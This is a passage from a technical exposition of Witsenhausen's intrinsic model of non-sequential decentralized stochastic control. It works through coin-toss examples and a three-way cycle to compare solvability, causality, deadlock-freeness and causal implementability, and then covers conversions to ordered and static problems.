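A static team has no arrows, so every group is a subsystem. A sequential system may have fewer subsystems, but its topology is always *T0*, which means that for any two decision makers, some subsystem contains one and not the other. The earlier decision maker and everyone before it in the order form such a subsystem, because this group contains all its members' predecessors and excludes the later decision maker.

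The converse holds if there is no self-information. A system that is not sequential then has a cycle with at least two members. Any subsystem that contains one member of the cycle must also contain that member's predecessor on the cycle, and therefore every member of the cycle. The topology is therefore not T0.

The converse fails when self-information is allowed. A system with a single decision maker who observes its own decision before making it has only two subsystems, the empty group and the whole system. Its topology is T0 because there are no two decision makers to separate, but the system is not sequential because the decision maker is its own predecessor. It is not a static team either, even though every group is a subsystem. The same problem arises in larger systems because adding a loop to the graph never changes which groups are subsystems, so one has to check for loops separately.

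The six versions of the coin problem have no loops, so their graphs and topologies give the same classification.

| Version | Arrows | Possible orders | Number of subsystems, including the empty group | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all six | 8 | static team |
| 2 | A → C | A–B–C, A–C–B, B–A–C | 6 | sequential |
| 3 | A → C, B → C | A–B–C, B–A–C | 5 | sequential |
| 4 | A → B | A–B–C, A–C–B, C–A–B | 6 | sequential |
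| 5 | A → B, B → A | none | 4 | not sequential |
| 6 | A → B, B → A | none | 4 | not sequential |

In versions 5 and 6, the four subsystems are the empty group, {C}, {A, B} and the whole system. A and B always appear together, so the topology is not T0.

### The parallel with causal graphs

Statisticians use similar graphs to represent causes and effects. In the models developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable is a function of its own random noise and of other variables, called its parents. An arrow leads from each parent to the variable, and the usual assumption is that the graph has no cycles. Without cycles, one can simulate the model by first generating the variables without parents and then following the arrows.

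Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, translate structural causal models into Witsenhausen's model. Each variable corresponds to a decision maker and its function to a policy. Its parents correspond to the decision maker's predecessors, provided that every listed parent affects the variable. The main difference is that a causal graph without cycles has an order from the start, whereas in Witsenhausen's model the information fields determine whether an order exists.

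The two kinds of graph also treat randomness differently. In version 3, {A} and {B} are separate subsystems with no arrow between them, but their decisions may be correlated because A and B both see coin X. The precedence graph leaves out the state of nature, so it does not show this. In the causal models that Heymann and colleagues consider, each variable has its own independent source of randomness, so a coin that affects two variables has to be a variable in the graph.

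Heymann and colleagues also define precedence for a restricted set of configurations, since some arrows matter only in some of them. This restricted definition distinguishes versions 5 and 6, which have the same graph. In version 5, only the arrow from B to A remains when X = 1 and only the arrow from A to B when X = 0, so the graph has no cycle for either value of X. In version 6, both arrows remain however the coins land.

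## Testing whether a problem without a fixed order has an outcome

In a sequential system, an analyst can solve the closed-loop equations u_k = γ_k(ω, u) one at a time in the fixed order, so every policy profile leads to exactly one set of decisions. This method doesn't work if the precedence graph has a cycle. The analyst then has to check whether the equations still have exactly one solution, and whether the decision makers could reach it by acting in turn. Some systems have exactly one solution that the decision makers can't reach this way.

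### Solvability

In version 6 of the coin problem, A and B observe only each other's decisions. If A copies b and B chooses the opposite of a, the equations a = b and b = 1 − a have no solution. If B copies a instead, the equations a = b and b = a have two solutions, a = b = 0 and a = b = 1.

A and B each have four policies: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the other, and do the opposite. In 12 of the 16 pairs of policies, at least one of them always chooses 0 or always chooses 1. That choice and the other's policy determine the other's choice, so the equations have one solution. In the remaining four pairs, both react to each other. The equations have two solutions if both copy or both do the opposite, and none if one copies and the other does the opposite.

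In a finite problem, the two kinds of failure occur together. At any configuration (ω, u), a fraction 1/|U_k| of decision maker k's policies prescribe u_k, where |U_k| is the number of decisions available to k. Each combination of decisions therefore solves the equations for a fraction 1/(|U₁| × … × |U_N|) of all policy profiles. There are |U₁| × … × |U_N| combinations, so for every state of nature the average number of solutions per profile is 1. If one profile has no solution, another must have at least two, and vice versa, so it is enough to check that every profile has at least one solution, or that none has more than one.

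A system is *solvable* if, for every policy profile γ and every state of nature ω, exactly one combination of decisions satisfies the closed-loop equations. Heymann and colleagues call this property "playability" in their work on games. In a solvable system, each profile γ has a *solution map* M_γ, which assigns the resulting decisions to every ω. Because the definition covers all profiles, including ones nobody would want to use, solvability depends only on the information structure. Version 6 is not solvable, although 24 of its 32 policy profiles have exactly one solution.

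Game trees need no such condition. Witsenhausen remarked, in a passage that Heymann and colleagues quote, that one finds the outcome by following the branches that the policies select, and "this is an explicit procedure". The intrinsic model has no explicit procedure until someone shows that a suitable order exists.

### When a solvable system has an expected cost

If A and B copy each other in version 6, a = b = 0 and a = b = 1 are both solutions. If the cost is a + b, the first solution has cost 0 and the second has cost 2. The model does not determine which solution occurs, so the profile has no expected cost. Teneketzis makes this point with a pair of copying policies and concludes that the optimisation problem is not well posed.

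Solvability removes this ambiguity. The expected cost of γ is then the average of c(ω, M_γ(ω)) over the states of nature, where c is the cost function. Infinite sets require a further condition, because an event such as "the cost is below 5" has a probability only if it belongs to the σ-field on Ω. Every policy is measurable by definition, but M_γ comes from solving several equations at once, so its measurability does not follow immediately. A system has *solvability with measurability* if it is solvable and every solution map is measurable.

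This extra condition holds whenever the decision sets are countable and each single decision counts as an event in its decision set. The states of nature that lead to a fixed combination u are those with γ_k(ω, u) = u_k for every k, and they form an event because the policies are measurable. There are only countably many combinations, so the states that lead to any given set of combinations form a countable union of such events, which is also an event.

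Andersland and Teneketzis proved that the condition also holds automatically when Ω and the decision sets are *Souslin spaces*. These are roughly the images of standard Borel spaces under measurable maps, and they include all standard Borel spaces. In this setting, the set of states of nature that lead to a decision in a given set D is a projection of a measurable set, and so is the set of states that lead to a decision outside D. Such a projection need not be an event, but two complementary projections in a Souslin space always are. In 1996 Teneketzis described the general case as unsettled, but noted that most spaces of practical interest are Souslin.

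### Causality

Checking the equations for every policy profile soon becomes impractical. Witsenhausen looked for a condition on the information fields that would guarantee solvability without requiring one order for all cases. He let the order vary by using an *ordering function* φ, which assigns to each configuration an order of all N decision makers.

An arbitrary ordering function could place someone first on the basis of decisions that nobody has yet made, so Witsenhausen imposed two requirements at each position in the order. The state of nature and the decisions already made must determine both who acts next and everything that decision maker observes. A system has *causality* if at least one ordering function meets both requirements throughout.

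To write this in symbols, let s = (s₁, …, s_k) be a list of different decision makers, and let H_s be the set of configurations whose order under φ begins with s. The system is causal if there is a φ such that, for every such list s,

E ∩ H_s ∈ F({s₁, …, s_(k−1)}) for every event E in J_(s_k).

As before, F(S) contains the events that depend only on the state of nature and the decisions of the decision makers in S. The whole set H belongs to every information field, so we can set E = H, which gives H_s ∈ F({s₁, …, s_(k−1)}). This is the requirement about who acts next. The other events E give the requirement about what that decision maker observes.

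If φ assigns the same order to every configuration, H_s is all of H when the order begins with s, and is empty otherwise. The condition then reduces to J_(s_k) ⊂ F({s₁, …, s_(k−1)}), which is the definition of a sequential system. Every sequential system is therefore causal.

Causality does not require the decision makers to know their own positions in the order of action. *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* describes an umpire who knows the state of nature and all earlier decisions, and can therefore name the next person to act. That person may know much less than the umpire.

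### The coin that determines the order

Version 5 has no fixed order, because coin X determines whether A sees B's decision or B sees A's. An ordering function can assign the order A–B–C when X = 0 and B–A–C when X = 1.

| Coin X | Position | Decision maker | What that decision maker observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | A | X = 0 |
| 0 | second | B | X = 0 and a |
| 0 | third | C | nothing |
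| 1 | first | B | X = 1 |
| 1 | second | A | X = 1 and b |
| 1 | third | C | nothing |

The condition holds for s = (A), for which H_s is the event X = 0. A cannot distinguish any two configurations in H_s, so the intersection of H_s with any event in J_A is either H_s or the empty set, and both belong to F(∅). For s = (A, B), H_s is again the event X = 0. B's field divides it by the value of a, and the two parts belong to F({A}). The same argument with A and B exchanged covers X = 1. C's field contains only H and the empty set, so the condition also holds for C in third place, or in any other.

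A's policy consists of a decision a₀ for X = 0 and a rule f that gives a decision for each value of b when X = 1. There are 2 × 4 = 8 such policies. B likewise has a decision b₁ for X = 1 and a rule g for X = 0 that responds to a. C has a constant decision c₀. For all 128 policy profiles, the only solution is

a = a₀, b = g(a₀), c = c₀ if X = 0,

a = f(b₁), b = b₁, c = c₀ if X = 1.

Suppose that in version 5, A chooses 1 when X = 0 and copies b when X = 1, while B chooses 0 when X = 1 and does the opposite of a when X = 0. Copying and doing the opposite left version 6 without a solution, but in version 5 the two rules never apply together. So a = 1 and b = 0 if X = 0, and a = b = 0 if X = 1. With a cost of a + b and a fair coin, the expected cost is 1/2.

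The system remains causal if A sees only X·b and B sees only (1 − X)·a, and neither sees the coin. The same ordering function works, because A's reading is always 0 when X = 0, whatever B decides. But when A reads 0, A cannot tell whether X = 0 and A is acting first, or X = 1 and B has already chosen 0.

### Why a causal system has exactly one outcome

Witsenhausen proved in 1971 that causality implies solvability with measurability. The proof builds the solution one decision at a time.

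Fix a policy profile γ and a state of nature ω. Whether a configuration belongs to H_(j), the set in which decision maker j comes first, depends only on ω. The state of nature therefore determines a single first decision maker, s₁. What s₁ observes also depends only on ω, so s₁'s policy gives one decision, v₁, whatever the others decide.

By the causality condition, all configurations that contain this ω and in which s₁ chooses v₁ have the same second decision maker, s₂, who cannot distinguish between them. The policy of s₂ therefore prescribes the same decision, v₂, for all of them. Repeating this argument narrows the configurations to one after N steps.

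Its decisions satisfy the closed-loop equations, because the policy prescribes each one at every configuration still under consideration at that step. No other solution exists, because the policy allows s₁ to choose only v₁ for this ω, so s₂ must then choose v₂, and so on down the order.

The same construction shows that the solution map is measurable. The first decision is a measurable function of ω, defined by a finite number of cases according to who acts first. Each later decision is a measurable function of ω and the decisions before it. A composition of measurable functions is measurable, so every decision is a measurable function of ω alone. *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* gives a short version of this proof by induction.

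### A solvable system in which nobody can start

The converse is false, as Witsenhausen also showed in 1971. One counterexample has three decision makers, A, B and C, and no coins. Each chooses 0 or 1 and has a display that depends on the other two decisions.

- A observes (1 − b)c, which is 1 only if b = 0 and c = 1.
- B observes (1 − c)a, which is 1 only if c = 0 and a = 1.
- C observes (1 − a)b, which is 1 only if a = 0 and b = 1.

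Each policy specifies one decision for reading 0 and one for reading 1, so each decision maker has four policies, and there are 64 profiles. The symbols a₀, b₀ and c₀ denote the decisions after reading 0, and a₁, b₁ and c₁ denote those after reading 1.

No two displays can show 1 at the same time. A's display shows 1 only if c = 1, and B's only if c = 0. A and C conflict in the same way over b, and B and C over a. At least two decision makers therefore read 0 in any solution. If A reads 1, then B and C read 0, so b₀ = 0 and c₀ = 1. If B reads 1, then c₀ = 0 and a₀ = 1, and if C reads 1, then a₀ = 0 and b₀ = 1. If nobody reads 1, then a₀, b₀ and c₀ must all be equal. These four cases do not overlap, and together they cover all eight values of (a₀, b₀, c₀).

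| (a₀, b₀, c₀) | Who reads 1 | Only solution (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | nobody | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | nobody | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 1) | A | (a₁, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0) | B | (1, b₁, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1) | C | (0, 1, c₁) |

Each row gives exactly one solution for every choice of a₁, b₁ and c₁, so all 64 profiles have exactly one solution and the system is solvable. Since the decision sets are finite, it also has solvability with measurability.

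Nevertheless, no ordering function can satisfy the causality condition. Whoever acts first must have an observation that does not depend on any decision, but every display can show either 0 or 1, depending on what the other two decide. Suppose that each decision maker copies the reading on their display. The only solution is (0, 0, 0), which someone who knew all three policies could find by trying the eight combinations. The decision makers cannot reach it by acting in turn, because A must wait for b or c, B for c or a, and C for a or b.

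Of the 64 profiles, 56 avoid this problem because at least one person always makes the same choice, whatever their display shows. For example, if A always chooses 0, B's display must show 0, so B can act second and C third. If A always chooses 1, C's display must show 0, so C can act second and B third. In the other eight, everyone's choice depends on their display, so all three are left waiting.

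*Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* multiplies all three readings by a random ω that is either 0 or 1. When ω = 0, every display shows 0 and any decision maker can start. When ω = 1, the decision makers face the cycle described here. A system may therefore run normally in some states of nature and stop in others.

A solvable system without causality can still serve as a probability model. Heymann and colleagues add noise to a mirror image of the three-way cycle:

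Z₁ = Z₂(1 − Z₃) ⊕ W₁ ⊕ N₁

Z₂ = Z₃(1 − Z₁) ⊕ W₂ ⊕ N₂

Z₃ = Z₁(1 − Z₂) ⊕ N₃

⊕ means addition modulo 2, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The two W's and three N's are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.1. One cannot generate Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ one after another, so Heymann and colleagues try all eight combinations for each set of noise values and keep the only one that satisfies the equations. When Z₁ = 0 and Z₂ = 1, W₂ equals 1 with probability 0.1 if W₁ = 0 and 0.474 if W₁ = 1. If Z₃ is also known, W₁ gives no further information about W₂, because the equations then determine W₁ ⊕ N₁ and W₂ ⊕ N₂ separately.

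### Deadlock-freeness and causal implementability

So solvability is too weak a condition for anyone running a system. In 1992 Mark Andersland and Demosthenis Teneketzis introduced two properties that address this problem.

A system is *deadlock-free* if, for every policy profile and every state of nature, the decisions can be ordered so that none depends on itself or on a later one. The order may change with the profile and the state of nature. The three-way cycle is not deadlock-free because of the eight profiles in which everyone reacts to the display.

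Deadlock-freeness refers to every policy profile, which makes it hard to check. *Causal implementability* expresses the same idea through the information fields. It requires an ordering function φ such that, in each configuration, what each decision maker observes depends only on the state of nature and the decisions of those earlier in the order. More exactly, take a configuration h whose order under φ is (s₁, …, s_N). For each k, let C_k(h) be the set of configurations that agree with h on the state of nature and on the decisions of s₁, …, s_(k−1). Then every event E in J_(s_k) must satisfy

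E ∩ C_k(h) = ∅ or E ∩ C_k(h) = C_k(h).

In other words, s_k cannot distinguish between any of the configurations in C_k(h).

Causality also requires that nature and the earlier decisions determine who acts next. Under causal implementability, the order φ assigns may depend on decisions that have yet to be made. For version 5, φ could keep the order A–B–C when X = 0, and use B–A–C when X = 1 and b = 0 and C–B–A when X = 1 and b = 1. Each decision maker still observes only the coin and earlier decisions, so this φ satisfies causal implementability. It violates causality because whether C acts first depends on a decision that B has yet to make. Teneketzis gives a similar example. Neither example shows that the two properties differ, since another ordering function may satisfy causality, as one does in version 5.

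Andersland and Teneketzis proved that causality implies causal implementability, which is equivalent to deadlock-freeness and implies solvability with measurability. The three-way cycle shows that solvability with measurability does not imply deadlock-freeness. They also defined these properties for individual policy profiles, which is useful when only some profiles cause a deadlock.

### Checking a finite problem and drawing its tree

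In a finite problem, one can test for causal implementability without guessing an ordering function. The test starts with a single state of nature.

1. Find a decision maker whose observation is the same whatever anyone decides, and let that decision maker act first.
2. For each possible first decision, find another decision maker whose observation no longer depends on any decision still to come. That decision maker acts second.
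3. Continue along every branch until everyone has acted, and then repeat the procedure for the other states of nature.

If several decision makers are ready at the same point, it does not matter which of them acts first. Suppose that the system is causally implementable and some decision makers have already acted. Any configuration consistent with the state of nature and their decisions has an order under φ. The first decision maker in that order who has not yet acted observes only nature and the decisions of those who have. That decision maker is therefore ready, so the procedure cannot get stuck.

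If the procedure gets stuck, every remaining decision maker can still distinguish at least two of the configurations that are possible at that point. A policy profile in which each of them reacts to such a difference leaves them all waiting, so the system is not deadlock-free. The analyst then has to examine the closed-loop equations to find out whether it is at least solvable. The procedure gets stuck before A or B can act in both version 6 and the three-way cycle, but only the three-way cycle is solvable.

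When the procedure succeeds, each choice of who acts next depends only on the state of nature and the decisions already made, so the resulting ordering function satisfies Witsenhausen's stronger condition. Causal implementability therefore implies causality in finite problems. Andersland and Teneketzis proved that this holds whenever Ω and the decision sets are countable and each single state of nature is an event.

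The Don Juan example passes the test despite the cycles in its graph. After the first call, the woman who receives it can answer, because her telephone rings whatever happens later. The second caller can then act third, and the other woman acts last because whether her telephone rings depends on the second call. The order in this example is determined by an earlier decision rather than a coin toss.

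*Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* contains an example in which randomness and decisions both affect the order. A random bit determines whether decision maker (DM) 1 or DM 2 starts. When DM 1 starts, DM 2's observation depends on the product u₁u₃. If u₁ = 0, the product is 0 whatever u₃ is, so DM 2 can act next. If u₁ = 1, DM 2 must wait for u₃, but DM 3's observation does not depend on u₂, so DM 3 can act next.

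The branches produced by the procedure form a game tree. The tree starts with a chance move that selects the state of nature, and each later branching point belongs to the next person to act. Branching points where that person has the same observation form an information set. Conversely, a game tree gives an order along each of its paths, and what a person knows at a branching point depends only on the path that leads there. A finite game therefore has a game tree exactly when its information structure is causally implementable. Teneketzis states this result for games with a finite number of decisions. The three-way cycle has exactly one outcome for each policy profile, but it has no game tree.

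### The 2025 theorem for uncountable sets

The step-by-step procedure requires a separate choice for every state of nature and every series of earlier decisions. With uncountable sets, these choices may produce sets H_s that are not events, and the ordering function then fails Witsenhausen's condition. In 1996 Teneketzis therefore listed as an open question whether causal implementability implies causality in general.

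Omar Mrani-Zentar, Ryan Simpson and Serdar Yüksel address this question in the August 2025 version of *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited*. They number imaginary decision makers by their position in the order, so the k-th reading belongs to whoever acts k-th. Let F*(k − 1) be the σ-field of events about the state of nature and the first k − 1 decisions, whoever makes them. Their version of causal implementability requires F*(k − 1) to contain every event about the k-th reading. Their version of causality also requires F*(k − 1) to contain the events that identify the first k people to act. They present this definition as more general than Witsenhausen's.

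Their theorem shows that every causally implementable system on standard Borel spaces has a corresponding causal system in which all the original policies remain available and have the same costs. The two properties are thus equivalent up to a change in how one describes the system. The proof relabels the readings so that no two decision makers can receive the same one, for example by adding each person's name to the reading. The k-th reading then identifies who is acting, so F*(k − 1) contains that information too.

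This form of the test for causal implementability requires these labels. With bare readings of 0 and 1, the three-way cycle would pass, because the order can be chosen in hindsight so that whoever reads 1 goes last, or C if nobody does. The first and second readings are then always 0, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two decisions differ. All three readings are functions of earlier decisions, but the system still has a deadlock. When the readings carry names, the first reading depends on who acts first, which in turn depends on later decisions, so the system correctly fails the test.

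The theorem therefore answers Teneketzis's question for standard Borel spaces when the readings are labelled with names and the condition is stated in terms of σ-fields. The 1992 definition instead states the condition for one configuration at a time. Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel derive their version from that definition only for countable sets, where Andersland and Teneketzis had already proved the equivalence. For uncountable sets, answering the question as Teneketzis originally worded it requires a further argument.

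The table lists the implications between the properties, with "solvability (M)" standing for solvability with measurability.

| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| sequential system | causality | yes, with a constant ordering function |
| causality | sequential system | no; version 5 is a counterexample |
| causality | causal implementability | yes |
| causal implementability | causality | yes for countable sets; yes for standard Borel spaces in the 2025 form, with named readings |
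| causal implementability | deadlock-freeness | yes |
| deadlock-freeness | causal implementability | yes |
| deadlock-freeness | solvability (M) | yes |
| solvability (M) | deadlock-freeness | no; the three-way cycle is a counterexample |
| solvability | solvability (M) | yes for countable decision sets or Souslin spaces; unsettled in general in 1996 |

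## Running and optimising a system whose order is not fixed

A designer could avoid the tests for causality and deadlock by fixing the order of decisions, but some systems do not suit a fixed order. Teneketzis's examples are packet-switched networks, where routing, buffering and reassembly depend on one another, and distributed databases, where the scheduling and locking of transactions depend on each other. Engineers usually call a system causal if its outputs depend only on past and present inputs. As Andersland and Teneketzis point out in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I* (1992), this definition assumes that the time order of all inputs and outputs is known in advance.

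### When a fixed order makes the result worse

Andersland and Teneketzis also found that a system without a fixed order can perform better than one with a fixed order. A change to version 5 of the coin problem shows how. A and B both see coin X, which still determines who acts first (A if X = 0, B if X = 1). Now only the first to act sees coin Y, and the second sees the first's decision. C plays no part. A and B must each name the face of Y, and each wrong answer adds a penalty of 1.

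A and B each have four cells and therefore 16 policies, so there are 256 policy profiles. In the best one, whoever sees Y names it and the other copies that answer. Both are then always right, so the expected cost is 0.

If A always acts first, it cannot use B's decision, so when X = 1 it knows nothing about Y and is wrong half the time. The expected cost is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same holds if B always acts first. In 192 of the 256 profiles, at least one of the two ignores the other's decision, so a fixed order is possible. The best of these has an expected cost of 1/4, and the only profile with an expected cost of 0 is among the other 64.

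The private observation of Y is essential to this example. In the original version 5, A and B both see X and nothing else random. Each can work out the other's decision from X and the other's policy, so a fixed order would not increase the cost.

### Testing one policy profile at a time

A system that fails the causality test may still run under many of its policy profiles, as the three-way cycle does under 56 of its 64. Teneketzis notes that this is common in routing, flow control and concurrency control, where only some protocols avoid deadlock. He suggests optimising only over the profiles that work, which requires tests that apply to one profile at a time.

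The definition of solvability applies directly to a single profile. The single-profile version of causality considers only the information that each decision maker's policy uses. Its ordering function is defined only for configurations that can occur under the profile, and every state of nature must have at least one. In each such configuration, the state of nature and the earlier decisions must determine what the next policy prescribes, regardless of later decisions. A profile that satisfies this version of causality has an expected cost and cannot deadlock.

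Teneketzis illustrates the difference with three decision makers, called A, B and C here, and a state of nature ω that is 0 or 1.

- A observes ω.
- B observes a reading that is 1 if a = c = 1 or if ω = a = c = 0, and is 0 otherwise.
- C observes ω·b.

B and C both copy their readings. The table compares two policies for A.

| A's policy | ω | a | Who can act after A | Solutions (b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
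| a = 1 − ω | 0 | 1 | C, then B | (0, 0) |
| a = 1 − ω | 1 | 0 | B, then C | (0, 0) |
| a = ω | 0 | 0 | C, then B | (1, 0) |
| a = ω | 1 | 1 | nobody | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

When ω = 0, C's reading is 0 whatever B does, so C can act before B. When ω = 1 and a = 0, B's reading is 0 whatever C does, so B can act before C. But when ω = a = 1, B's reading equals c and C's reading equals b, so each has to wait for the other. The system can therefore run under the profile with a = 1 − ω, but under the profile with a = ω it deadlocks when ω = 1.

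Both profiles use the same information, so any information structure that allows the first also allows the second and is therefore not solvable. The designer cannot validate the first profile by testing the whole information structure and has to test the profile itself.

In this example, 8 of the 64 profiles fail: those in which A chooses 1 when ω = 1 and both B and C react to their readings. Requiring A to choose 0 when ω = 1 would exclude all 8, but also 24 profiles that work. To keep those 24, the designer has to check combinations of policies, because whether B may react to its reading depends on the policies of A and C.

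### Sensors that report too late

A system with a causal information structure can also deadlock if a sensor waits for an input it does not need. Teneketzis shows this with the variant of version 5 in which A sees only X·b and B sees only (1 − X)·a. If X = 0, A's sensor can report 0 immediately, because the product is 0 whatever B decides. A simpler sensor might wait for both X and b before multiplying them. The two sensors give the same reading in every configuration, so they induce the same information field.

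With the simpler sensor, the system deadlocks when X = 0, because A's sensor cannot report until B has decided, and B's sensor cannot report until A has decided. When X = 1, B's sensor reports 0 immediately, B acts, and A's sensor can then report. If a fair coin determines X, the system deadlocks half the time, even though its information fields pass the test for causality.

To prevent this, every sensor must report as soon as the state of nature and the earlier decisions determine its reading. A's faster sensor has to monitor X alone as well as X and b together, and Teneketzis expects it to need more input ports and processors. Faster reports also let more decisions happen in parallel. In 1996, he described finding the best balance between parallel operation and simple sensors as an open problem.

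### Adding a decision maker who guesses

Most optimisation methods assume a fixed order of decisions. Andersland's *Decoupling non-sequential stochastic control problems* (1991) shows how to convert many problems without a fixed order into problems that have one. His method adds an imaginary decision maker, which this report calls the guesser, so a problem with N decisions becomes one with N + 1.

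1. The guesser observes the state of nature and guesses the decision of every original decision maker.
2. Each original decision maker receives the observation that would result if all the guesses were correct, and then applies their own policy.
3. If all N decisions match the guesses, the team receives the original reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

The method assumes rewards that are bounded and never negative. Subtracting a bounded cost from its largest possible value gives such a reward. In the new problem, the guesser always acts first. The others observe the guesses instead of each other's decisions, so they can act in any order.

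If the decisions match the guesses, they satisfy the closed-loop equations of the original problem, because each policy has responded to the actual decisions. If the original system is causally implementable, each profile has exactly one solution for every state of nature. Any other guess gives no reward, so the guesser can do no better than guess that solution every time, and the expected reward then equals that of the original profile. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both problems.

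So if the guesser's policy and a profile together come within ε of the best reward in the new problem, the profile alone comes within ε of the best reward in the original problem, and the analyst can discard the guesser's policy. The conversion also requires that countably many events generate the σ-field of each decision set, so that the event "all guesses are correct" has a probability. Most spaces used in practice satisfy this condition.

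The argument needs only solvability with measurability, so it also works for the three-way cycle. But the best profile for the cycle might deadlock, so solving the converted problem would not guarantee a profile that the decision makers can carry out.

In the example where A and B name coin Y, the reward can be 2 minus the number of wrong answers. Suppose A and B follow their best policies. If the guesser always guesses the correct face for both, the expected reward is 2. If it always guesses 0 for both, the guesses match only when Y = 0, so the expected reward is 1.

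Andersland concludes that a large class of problems with N decisions and no fixed order are no harder than the hardest ordered problems with N + 1 decisions. This comparison is based on the number of decisions, but the guesser's decision is much larger than the others because it contains a guess for everyone. In the example, the guesser chooses one of four pairs of guesses in each of four states of nature, and so has 4⁴ = 256 policies. Combined with the 256 original profiles, these give 65,536 possibilities. The converted problem has a fixed order, but searching it directly takes longer than searching the original.

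### Relabelling decision makers by when they act

In *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited*, Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel convert a causal system into one with a fixed order without increasing the number of decision makers. They replace the original decision makers with the imaginary ones described earlier, the k-th of whom applies the policy of whichever original decision maker acts k-th. The order is fixed because the first imaginary decision maker always acts before the second, and so on.

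For version 5, the three imaginary decision makers can be called First, Second and Third.

| Imaginary decision maker | If X = 0 | If X = 1 | Observes | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | X | 4 |
| Second | B | A | X and First's decision | 16 |
| Third | C | C | nothing | 2 |

The new system has 4 × 16 × 2 = 128 policy profiles, one for each profile of version 5. Its only arrow leads from First to Second. The cost function must account for who made each decision. If the original cost is 2a + b, and u₁ and u₂ are the decisions of First and Second, the new cost is 2u₁ + u₂ when X = 0 and u₁ + 2u₂ when X = 1. A cost of a + b becomes u₁ + u₂.

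The profiles match because A and B both see X and therefore know whether they are acting first or second. The profiles no longer match in the variant where A sees only X·b and B sees only (1 − X)·a. There, A's response to a reading of 0 determines both First's decision when X = 0 and Second's decision when X = 1 and B has chosen 0. Letting First and Second choose their policies freely would therefore allow combinations that A cannot carry out.

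For example, suppose that the team succeeds if a = 1 when X = 0, and if a = b = 0 when X = 1. A failure costs 1. A reads 0 in both cases, so A would have to respond to the same reading in two different ways. The real team therefore fails in at least one case, and its expected cost is at least 1/2. If First and Second could choose freely, the expected cost would be 0. Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel avoid this error by keeping the original policies. An analyst who applies a theorem about ordered problems to the relabelled system must check that the theorem allows the policies of First and Second to be linked in this way.

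### Making the relabelled system static

The relabelled system is still dynamic, because First's decision changes what Second observes. A *static reduction* rewrites a problem so that observations no longer depend on decisions, without changing what the decision makers can achieve. In version 5, one can replace the decision that Second observes with the result Z of a fair coin toss that is independent of everything else. To correct for this, one multiplies the cost by 2 if Z equals First's decision and by 0 otherwise.

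One example is the version 5 profile from the previous section that had an expected cost of 1/2 when the cost was a + b. After relabelling, First chooses 1 when X = 0 and 0 when X = 1. Second chooses the opposite of Z when X = 0 and copies Z when X = 1.

| X | Z | First's decision | Second's decision | Factor | Factor × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
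| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average is again 2/4 = 1/2. The same calculation works for every other profile, because Z matches First's decision half the time and the factor of 2 makes up for the half that receives no weight.

The general method replaces every reading with an independent draw from a fixed reference distribution μ_k. It requires an *absolute continuity condition*, which says that for every k there is a function f_k such that

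P(k-th reading lies in D | past) = ∫_D f_k(y, past) μ_k(dy)

for every event D about that reading. Here the past consists of the relevant random variables and all earlier readings and decisions. The new cost is the old cost multiplied by all the f_k, together with similar factors for who acts at each position. In the coin example, f₂ is the factor that equals 2 or 0.

The method also relies on causality. The past determines who acts next, so the distribution of the next reading, given the past, does not depend on anyone's policy. The factors f_k are therefore the same for every profile. Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel regard this as an advantage over Andersland's conversion, in which the policies enter the cost through the guesses.

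If each reading has countably many possible values, a suitable reference distribution always exists, because one can give every value a positive probability. Otherwise, one only needs to find a reference distribution for each original decision maker. The average of these N distributions is then suitable for every position in the order.

A sensor that reports an earlier real-valued decision exactly does not satisfy the condition. It reports the decision's value with probability 1, so the reference distribution would have to give positive probability to every real number, which no distribution can do. Adding Gaussian noise to the report solves this problem, because a single normal distribution can then serve as the reference for all decisions.

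### What the conversions make possible

Once a problem is static, the analyst can use results for ordered and static problems. *Sequential Stochastic Control (Single or Multi-Agent) Problems Nearly Admit Change of Measures* (2021) cites several proofs that use static reduction to show that an optimal policy profile exists. The same method shows that finite models can approximate general common-cost problems with an arbitrarily small error in cost.

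These results hold only under certain conditions, which the conversion may violate. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) warns that multiplying by the factors f_k can turn a continuous or bounded cost into one that is neither, although the factors behave well for most practical models, such as those with additive Gaussian noise. A changing order can cause a similar problem. If an earlier decision determines who acts next, a small change in that decision may switch the order and make the relabelled cost jump.

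When the absolute continuity condition fails, an approximation may still be possible. *Sequential Stochastic Control (Single or Multi-Agent) Problems Nearly Admit Change of Measures* proves that any ordered problem with a continuous, bounded cost and convex decision sets has an optimal cost arbitrarily close to that of a problem with a static reduction. This result applies to a relabelled system with exact sensors if its new cost and decision sets meet those requirements.

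Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel also see a use for static reduction in machine learning, because some learning algorithms require only that a static form exists and can run without an explicit formula for the new cost function. They report that these algorithms converge to an optimal profile for finite problems.

Neither conversion makes the optimum easy to compute. Relabelling leaves version 5 with the same 128 profiles, and the guesser adds more policies to search. Witsenhausen devised a recursive method for ordered problems, and *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* extends it to more general spaces. A converted problem can in principle use such a method, but Teneketzis says the computation in Witsenhausen's version is often forbidding, even for problems whose order was fixed from the start.

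## Comparing what decision makers know: classical and quasiclassical systems

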